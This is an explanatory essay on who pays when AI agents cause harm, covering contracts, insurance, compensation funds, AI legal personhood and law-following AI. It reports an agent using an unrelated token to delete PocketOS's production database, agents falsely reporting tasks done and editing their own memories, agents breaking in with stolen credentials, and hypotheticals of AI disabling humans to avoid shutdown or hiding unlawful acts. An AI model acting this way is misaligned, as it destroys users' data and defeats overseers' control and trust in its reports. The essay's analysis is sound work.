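On 24 April 2026 an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool made by Anysphere, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing routine work in a test environment and ran into a credential mismatch. It then found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider.

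PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds and removed the backups stored on the same volume. The most recent usable backup was three months old. The next day people arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane helped the firms reconstruct their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

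Railway keeps separate disaster backups and restored the database within half an hour of its chief executive and Crane making contact, as Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. The remaining harm was more than 30 hours of disruption and a great deal of emergency work.

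Crane blames both suppliers. The agent was instructed not to run certain destructive commands unless the user asked, and Crane says Railway gave no warning that a token created to manage web addresses could delete data. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies for Railway that narrower tokens were available, but concedes that the process made it easiest to create one with too much access. Users had 48 hours to undo a deletion made on Railway's website, while the command the agent used took effect at once. Railway has since added the same delay to that command. A court could plausibly find that all three companies had been careless.

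The suppliers' contracts could make that finding almost worthless. Cursor's *Terms of Service* make customers "solely responsible" if they let the tool run code without approval, and specifically mention data loss. They also exclude lost profits and limit all claims to six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater. A customer paying $40 a month could recover at most $240. According to ConductAtlas, these terms took effect in January 2026, three months before the deletion. Schneider (2025) notes in *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* that Anysphere had already added a warning in June 2025 that users bear all the risks of the tool's suggestions. Larger customers may negotiate a different agreement.

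Railway's terms for large customers, the *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (2026), similarly protect Railway. They make customers responsible for their own backups and for everything anyone does with the access Railway provides. If Railway fails to protect a customer's data properly and does not correct the problem, the customer's only remedy under that clause is to end the contract. Railway's general terms also cap damages.

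American courts usually enforce contractual limits on liability between businesses. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), however, the California Supreme Court held that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury. Many states also refuse to enforce a limit if the supplier was grossly negligent. PocketOS might do better with a claim about marketing, because Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as promising guardrails that can stop destructive commands. English law helps customers more, since a business that relies on its own standard terms must generally show that a limit on liability is reasonable.

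The car rental firms were in a worse position than PocketOS. They had no contract with Cursor or Railway, and their losses were purely financial, so a negligence claim against either company would probably fail. They could sue PocketOS under their contracts with it, but a small software company may limit its liability too, or lack the money to pay.

The PocketOS case is good evidence that contracts can leave customers with the loss, but not that AI agents created this problem. Railway's terms would have been just as restrictive if a PocketOS engineer had deleted the database by mistake. The difference with an AI agent is that Cursor's terms let the company sell a substitute for part of an engineer's work while accepting almost none of the cost of the substitute's mistakes.

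### Logs and registration

Good logs would help most when several agents or companies contributed to the harm. The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep logs of high-risk AI systems for at least six months, but many ordinary AI agents are not in that category. The logs also have to be accurate. Several agents in the Shapira study reported finishing tasks they had not finished, and they could edit the files that held their own memories and instructions. An agent's account of what it did is therefore weak evidence, and records kept by someone else are better. In the PocketOS case, for example, Railway had a record of the command itself.

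Logs do not identify an anonymous deployer, so some scholars want a register that links each AI agent to a person or company. Blycha and colleagues cite work by Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh, who point out that the infrastructure for identifying and registering agents is missing. The paper recommends that organisations deal only with registered agents. A bank could then refuse a payment request from an unregistered agent, and would know whom to pursue if a registered one caused a loss.

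Registration would help much less with break-ins. The agents that entered Hugging Face's systems used stolen credentials instead of requesting access, and PocketOS's agent had a valid token. Someone who wants to stay anonymous can also run an agent without registering it, or register it to a shell company. The register would mainly help with agents whose deployers are willing to follow the rules, though it could still make accidents easier to trace.

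### Compulsory insurance and compensation funds

Compulsory insurance would protect victims from a deployer's bankruptcy, as it does for car accidents. It would not help victims when everyone was careful, because a liability insurer pays only if its customer is liable. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 addresses this problem for self-driving cars. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim and can then claim against whoever was responsible. The victim does not have to prove that the software was defective. A similar rule for AI agents would also have to cover financial loss to help most of their victims.

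Blycha and colleagues warn that companies may stop using AI agents if they face strict liability and cannot practically insure against it. Insurers might be unwilling to sell the cover, partly because so many agents run on the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a given year. It expects to pay $100 million. If the accidents are independent, the total will rarely exceed $130 million. If all the companies use the same model, and a single flaw has a 1% chance each year of causing a claim at every one of them, the average is still $100 million, but in a bad year the insurer owes $10 billion.

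The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as later amended, requires each large reactor's operator to buy private insurance and to contribute to a shared pool if the damages from an accident exceed that coverage. Congress also capped the industry's total liability. AI developers could contribute to a pool in the same way, but a cap would leave some victims of a catastrophe dependent on the government for compensation.

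A compensation fund can pay even if no defendant is liable. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau uses a levy on insurers to compensate people hit by uninsured or untraceable drivers. A tax on each dose funds the US vaccine injury programme, which pays for certain injuries without proof of fault. The EU's product liability directive lets member states use or create such funds for victims who cannot recover because nobody is liable or the liable company is insolvent.

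A fund is the only one of these remedies that would reliably help the victim of an anonymous deployer. It would need a clear list of covered losses, since paying for every minor loss, such as a missed fitness class, would be expensive and invite false claims. It could also weaken developers' incentive to be careful unless those with worse safety records paid more. A levy to finance the fund would be hard to design for downloadable models, because a developer that gives its model away may earn nothing from it. A levy on revenue would therefore collect little from the companies whose models anonymous deployers can most easily use.

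## Would legal personhood for AI agents close the gaps, and what are the alternatives?

A compensation fund can pay a victim who has nobody to sue. Some scholars would instead make the AI agent itself a legal person, so that the victim could sue it. Whether that would help depends mostly on where the money for damages would come from.

Suppose a small company manages buildings and lets an AI agent control the heating and water. The agent opens the wrong valve and floods the shop downstairs, ruining $1 million of stock. Neither business has insurance. The company has $200,000 left and already owes other creditors $3 million. If the shop proves that the company was careless, it becomes a creditor, and the $200,000 has to cover $4 million of debts. Each creditor gets five cents on the dollar, so the shop receives $50,000. If the shop cannot prove carelessness, it receives nothing unless it has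 a claim against the agent's developer.

### A bundle of capacities

Legal personhood is a set of capacities that lawmakers can grant separately, such as owning property, making contracts, owing duties, suing and being sued. An American company has all of these and a right to free speech, but it cannot vote. Unlike a human being, it also cannot refuse to produce documents because they would incriminate it.

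A ship has far fewer capacities than an AI agent, yet under American maritime law a claimant can sue the ship itself and ask the court to seize and sell it. In *The China* (1868), a steamship sank another vessel because of a mistake by a harbour pilot whom New York law required the owner to use. The Supreme Court still held the ship liable, so its value was available to pay for the damage.

Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, deny that suing a ship makes it a person. In their view, naming an object as the defendant lets courts deal with owners who are absent or unknown. This works for ships because they are valuable and a court can stop them from leaving port. Selling one copy of an AI agent would raise almost nothing, since the model belongs to the developer and anyone can pay to use it.

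An AI agent could compensate the shop only if it had its own money or insurance and a court could reach the money. If the agent had a bank account in its name, a judge could order the bank to pay. If it held cryptocurrency and nobody else had the key, a court order might achieve nothing. The shop would also have to identify the right defendant, which would be difficult if thousands of copies of the model were running or the developer had replaced the model before the trial.

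If a legislature made the agent a person and did nothing else, the shop would win a judgment against a defendant with no money. The shop's one advantage would be that an agent that owed duties could commit a tort, and the building company would be liable for it as the agent's employer, even if the company had been careful. Since the company is insolvent, that claim is worth $50,000.

### Europe's "electronic persons"

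On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a new legal status for robots, under which the most sophisticated ones could eventually become "electronic persons" responsible for compensating for any damage they caused. Parliament's list of options also included compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

The EU's advisory bodies rejected electronic personhood, as *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) recounts. In 2017 the European Economic and Social Committee called it "not appropriate" and warned of moral hazard, meaning that people who do not have to pay for a robot's mistakes will take less care. In 2019 the Commission's expert group on AI recommended leaving liability with people and companies. Parliament abandoned the idea in October 2020, declaring in a resolution on AI liability that AI systems have neither legal personality nor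 human conscience.

An electronic person could have paid the shop only from insurance or a fund, and a legislature can require either without creating a new kind of legal person. The EU eventually reformed product liability instead.

### Companies under software control

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in 2015 that software could gain many of a company's legal capacities without new legislation. Someone sets up a limited liability company (LLC) as its only member, signs an operating agreement that makes the company do whatever a program decides, and then withdraws. The company can own property, make contracts and appear in court, but no human controls it.

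But many states dissolve an LLC that has had no members for a set period, often 90 days. Two companies that own each other might avoid dissolution. If the arrangement worked, the shop could sue the company but collect only what the founder had left in it.

Delaware, where more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are registered, is considering a supervised version in which a human or company remains the owner. On 26 October, James Comer, chair of the US House Oversight Committee, asked the governor for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Nobody had introduced the bill by 19 November 2026. AI agents already do some of a manager's work. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes a San Francisco shop where an AI agent orders stock, sets prices and hires staff.

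The Delaware General Assembly's draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would create the "artificial intelligence company" (AIC), managed by an AI agent. Its single owner would have to fund it so that its assets exceed its debts by a minimum amount set by the Secretary of State, and it would have to hold at least that amount in cash. The AIC would be the legal person and the AI agent would be its legal agent, which would settle by statute a question that agency law has left open. The programme would last 30 months and exclude banking.

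Suppose the building company had created an AIC to run its agent, with the minimum set at $250,000. The shop could sue the AIC and collect the $250,000, five times what it would get today, because the AIC has to pay its creditors before any money goes back to the owner.

It is less clear who would owe the other $750,000. The draft requires the owner to keep adding money so that the AIC stays adequately capitalised, and lets creditors enforce that duty. A $1 million debt would leave the AIC badly short, so the shop could demand that the owner make up the difference. But the draft also provides that the owner is not liable for the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise" merely because it is the owner. A court would have to decide which provision prevails. If the owner has the money to pay, that decision could determine whether the shop recovers all of its loss or only a quarter.

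The draft would also help with claims that require intent. A court would presume that the agent intended the foreseeable consequences of its acts, and that the AIC knew whatever the agent knew or could work out from its training. A customer misled by an AIC's agent could therefore allege fraud without finding a human who lied. Under *Sandstrom*, a criminal court could not use the presumption of intent in the same way.

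### States that forbid AI personhood

Other states, by contrast, have banned legal personhood for AI or are moving to do so. Idaho banned it in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Oklahoma's House passed its own ban by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, and Tennessee's legislature had passed one by 20 April, according to JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026). The Oklahoma bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, said AI should have no more rights "than a hammer would", as reported in Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*.

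Legislatures can repeal these laws, so The Regulatory Review overstates its objection that they close the question permanently while research on AI and consciousness continues. The bans would change little for the shop, because no state treats an AI agent as a person. They also may not stop software from running a company. The Idaho statute, reproduced in Idaho Pressbooks' *Idaho Legislation*, bars personhood for AI, animals and "environmental elements" but preserves it for companies and other entities that Idaho law recognised before July 2022. An Idaho court might have to decide whether a Delaware AIC is a company or an AI system.

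A bill planned in Kentucky would confirm that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it to avoid criminal liability, according to James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

### Would personhood protect the people behind the system?

In the best-known case against electronic persons, Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued in 2017 that personhood for AI would be "morally unnecessary and legally troublesome". A developer or deployer could blame the electronic person, which a court could not imprison and which might own only what its creators gave it. Air Canada's defence in *Moffatt* failed partly because its chatbot was not a separate legal entity, and the defence would have been much stronger if the law had made the chatbot one.

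The collapse of the International Tin Council shows how separate legal personhood can hurt creditors. Governments had set up the council to stabilise the price of tin, and in 1985 it ran out of money with debts of several hundred million pounds. The House of Lords held in 1989 that the creditors could not sue the member states because the council was a separate legal person. The governments later paid part of the debt in a settlement.

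To limit abuse of companies, courts sometimes "pierce the corporate veil" and make the owners pay, for example if they used a company to commit fraud. Mukherjee and Chang cite a 1991 study in which courts did so in about 40% of cases. A careful owner whose company has too little money to pay will often still avoid personal liability.

Two descriptions of the Delaware draft illustrate the dispute. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) presents the AIC as "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". Nay is chief executive of Norm Ai, which leads the partnership developing the framework, and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the bill's main drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that the bill seeks to protect owners from liability for what their AI does.

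Both descriptions are accurate. The draft gives the shop a defendant with some money, and it stops the shop from suing the owner merely because the AIC was the owner's instrument or legal agent. The owner remains liable for its own conduct, for fraud and for "willful" violations of law, which the draft defines broadly enough to include violations the owner should have recognised.

Bryson and colleagues' objection therefore depends on whether the humans remain liable. Suppose the building company had $10 million instead of $200,000. If the law made the agent the only defendant and gave it a $250,000 account, the shop would lose $750,000 that it might otherwise have recovered from the company. If the company remained liable alongside the agent, as employers do alongside employees, personhood would not shield the company, but the shop would rely mainly on the company's money.

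Hoel and Aguirre (2026) object more broadly in *The Rights Monster* that almost any right granted to AI, including control of a company, could gradually lead to more rights and leave humans with less power. They want natural persons to control every AI system, and courts to be able to read its decisions so that nobody can use the system to avoid liability. Their prediction is speculative, but their demands for human control and readable decisions do not depend on it.

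### Rights to own property and make contracts

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib of the University of Houston and Simon Goldstein of the University of Hong Kong propose making humans safer by letting future human-level AI systems make contracts, hold property and bring tort claims, as companies can.

Their argument uses game theory. A future AI system may have goals that humans want to change, so humans have a reason to shut it down and the system has a reason to disable them first. Suppose each side gets 3 points if neither attacks and 1 point if both do. If only one side attacks, it gets 5 points and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither attacked than if both did.

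Contract and property rights would let humans and AI agents trade. In an example with invented numbers, peace is worth 3 points to each side without trade and 8 with it, while attacking a peaceful opponent is worth 5. Trade therefore makes peace the better choice if the other side is also peaceful. But a side that expects an attack still does better to attack, so the rights make peace possible without guaranteeing it. The argument is also weaker if one side could easily win and take everything that trade would have provided.

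Salib and Goldstein are trying to prevent a conflict, so compensation is only a by-product. An AI system that owned money could lose it in a lawsuit, and could pay the shop if it had earned $1 million. But today's AI agents earn nothing for themselves, and a deployer would have less reason to use one that kept its earnings. Kolt also points out that AI agents do not value money by default, which suggests that the threat of damages would not make them careful.

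### Legal identity

Alexander and colleagues distinguish two kinds of legal person. A company is a fictional person, which the law creates for practical purposes and can dissolve. A human being is a non-fictional person, whose existence the law recognises through a "legal identity" and whose basic rights, such as freedom from slavery, a government cannot simply withdraw. They argue that an AI system could not start as a fictional person and later become a non-fictional one, because the two kinds of person get their rights from different sources.

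They judge each option by how coherent it would leave the law as a whole. On that test, they think systems like those of 2025 should remain legal objects, but a future system with sufficiently human-like abilities might deserve a legal identity because treating it as property would produce too many contradictions. Their examples are people who want to marry companion robots or leave them an inheritance. Maynard, by contrast, cites stories of people trying to marry AI companions as a reason to ban personhood.

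As long as the law treats the building agent as an object, its legal status gives the shop no new way to recover its losses. A future agent with a legal identity would have to pay from its own earnings, and nobody could sell or delete it to settle the debt. Its developer might not be liable at all, much as parents are generally not liable for the torts of their adult children. The victim could then go unpaid if the agent's earnings didn't cover the debt.

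Personhood would be most useful for an AI agent that has no owner, because the victim has nobody else to sue. Blycha and colleagues propose to prevent that situation with a registry that would refuse any agent without a clear owner. An agent that later lost its owner would lose its authority when its credentials expired or it failed to check in. This would limit further damage but would not pay for damage the agent had already caused.

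### A fund attached to each AI agent

Roman law let people who were not legal persons do business. An enslaved person could not own property, but a slaveholder could give them a fund to manage, called a *peculium*. Mukherjee and Chang explain that anyone who traded with the enslaved person could sue the slaveholder up to the value of the fund, or for the whole debt if the slaveholder had ordered the transaction. The Italian legal scholar Ugo Pagallo has borrowed this model, without defending slavery, to propose a "digital peculium" for robots.

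The rule covered contracts but not accidents. If an enslaved person damaged someone's property, the slaveholder had to pay in full or hand the person over to the victim. Under the rule, a slaveholder could deduct what the enslaved person owed them before other creditors received anything. A modern fund for victims would have to cover torts and pay the owner last. The Delaware draft comes close to this, since it ranks distributions the AIC owes its owner behind its debts to ordinary creditors.

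If the building agent had a $250,000 fund and the company's liability stopped there, the shop would receive $250,000. This is a better result than today's $50,000, but the limit would also apply to companies that could have paid in full. Suppose a proportion p of deployers are as insolvent as the building company, the rest can pay $1 million, and victims can prove their claims in every case. The fund leaves victims better off on average only if

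$250,000 > p × $50,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000,000

which requires p to be more than about 79%. The cap would therefore hurt victims unless nearly four in five deployers were insolvent.

Lawmakers could keep the fund and drop the cap. The shop would take the $250,000 and claim the remaining $750,000 from the building company. The company has $200,000 to meet $3.75 million of claims, so the shop would get another $40,000, for a total of $290,000. Deployers with enough money would still have to pay in full. The main drawback is that every deployer, including the careful ones, would have to set aside cash for each agent, which would be hardest on small businesses. A company that runs thousands of short-lived agents would also need a single fund to cover them all.

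### Functional equivalence and operational agency

The remaining alternatives would not give an AI agent any property. In *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) start from the difficulty of separating a human's contribution from the system's. They propose functional equivalence, which means allocating rights and responsibility as if the two contributions were interchangeable. In tort law, courts would stop asking where a harmful decision came from. Developers would be strictly liable in high-risk fields, businesses that deploy AI would face broader liability, and no-fault schemes like the US vaccine injury programme would cover common, less serious harm.

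They worry, among other things, that courts will otherwise blame the nearest human, and they cite a driver who pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter after a fatal crash in a Tesla with Autopilot engaged. But contributions are harder to separate in copyright, where a court may need to know whose idea something was. The shop needs to know only which companies built and ran the agent, which it does here, and not whether a human or the agent thought of opening the valve.

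If the law classed control of a building's water as high-risk, the developer would owe the shop the full $1 million, even if the developer had been careful. This is the best result for the shop under any of these proposals. But Mukherjee and Chang would reduce the liability of companies that followed good practice in testing and monitoring. The larger the reduction, the more of the loss would fall on the victims of careful companies, the people strict liability is supposed to help.

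Operational agency is the more cautious of the two proposals. It still requires fault, and it uses the AI system's characteristics as evidence of what the humans behind it did wrong. A court would treat the goals the system pursued as evidence of intent, its ability to predict outcomes as evidence of foreseeability, and its safeguards as evidence of how much care its makers took. A diagram of the causal links between people, companies and AI systems would help the court divide responsibility.

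In the shop's case, the court might find that the developer had trained the agent to cut water bills, that the agent's log listed flooding as a risk, and that nothing required it to check with a person before opening a valve at night. Together, these facts would make a good negligence case against the developer, which could pay the full $1 million. If the safeguards had been reasonable, the shop would recover at most the $50,000.

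Evidence about safeguards is the most convincing because it concerns choices that people made. Evidence that a harm was predicted is less reliable. Mukherjee and Chang suggest that a developer should not be able to claim ignorance of risks described in its training data. But a model trained on much of the internet has processed descriptions of almost every known danger, so their view would make nearly every accident foreseeable. A warning in the agent's log is better evidence, but only if somebody had a chance to read it or could have programmed the agent to stop. Evidence about the agent's goals can also mislead. Many developers train a general-purpose model simply to be helpful, and a court can learn little about a particular accident from that goal.

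### Law-following AI

All these proposals mainly address who pays after the damage. In *Law-Following AI 4*, Cullen O'Keefe (2022), who worked at OpenAI at the time, would rather have AI agents obey the law in the first place. He thinks it is a mistake to rely on the liability of the person an agent works for, because an agent that cares only about that person's finances has a reason to hide what it does.

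Suppose an unlawful shortcut would earn the agent's user $200,000 and cause $1 million of damage, and there is a 10% chance that anyone would trace it. The user's expected liability is $100,000, so the agent would take the shortcut, and better concealment would make it more attractive. O'Keefe points out that an agent that can estimate this liability must already be able to judge whether an act is unlawful. Its developer might as well train it not to break the law at all, since an unlawful act is still unlawful when it is concealed.

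A later version of the proposal would place legal duties on AI agents without giving them rights. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a commentary on the proposal, calls this "legal actorship without legal personhood". An agent would have to refuse unlawful instructions but could not own property or sue. The commentary objects that developers train modern AI systems rather than writing rules for their behaviour, so they cannot guarantee by design that the systems will obey the law. The Hugging Face incident supports both the proposal and the objection, because one of the agents recognised that the attack might be unauthorised but the attack continued.

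A legal duty on the agent would not itself pay for the shop's stock. It might not have prevented the flood either, because an agent trying to obey the law can still open the wrong valve. But it could make the mistake a tort for which the building company is liable as the agent's employer, which would again get the shop $50,000. To get the full $1 million, the shop would need a law that also made developers liable when their agents broke the law.
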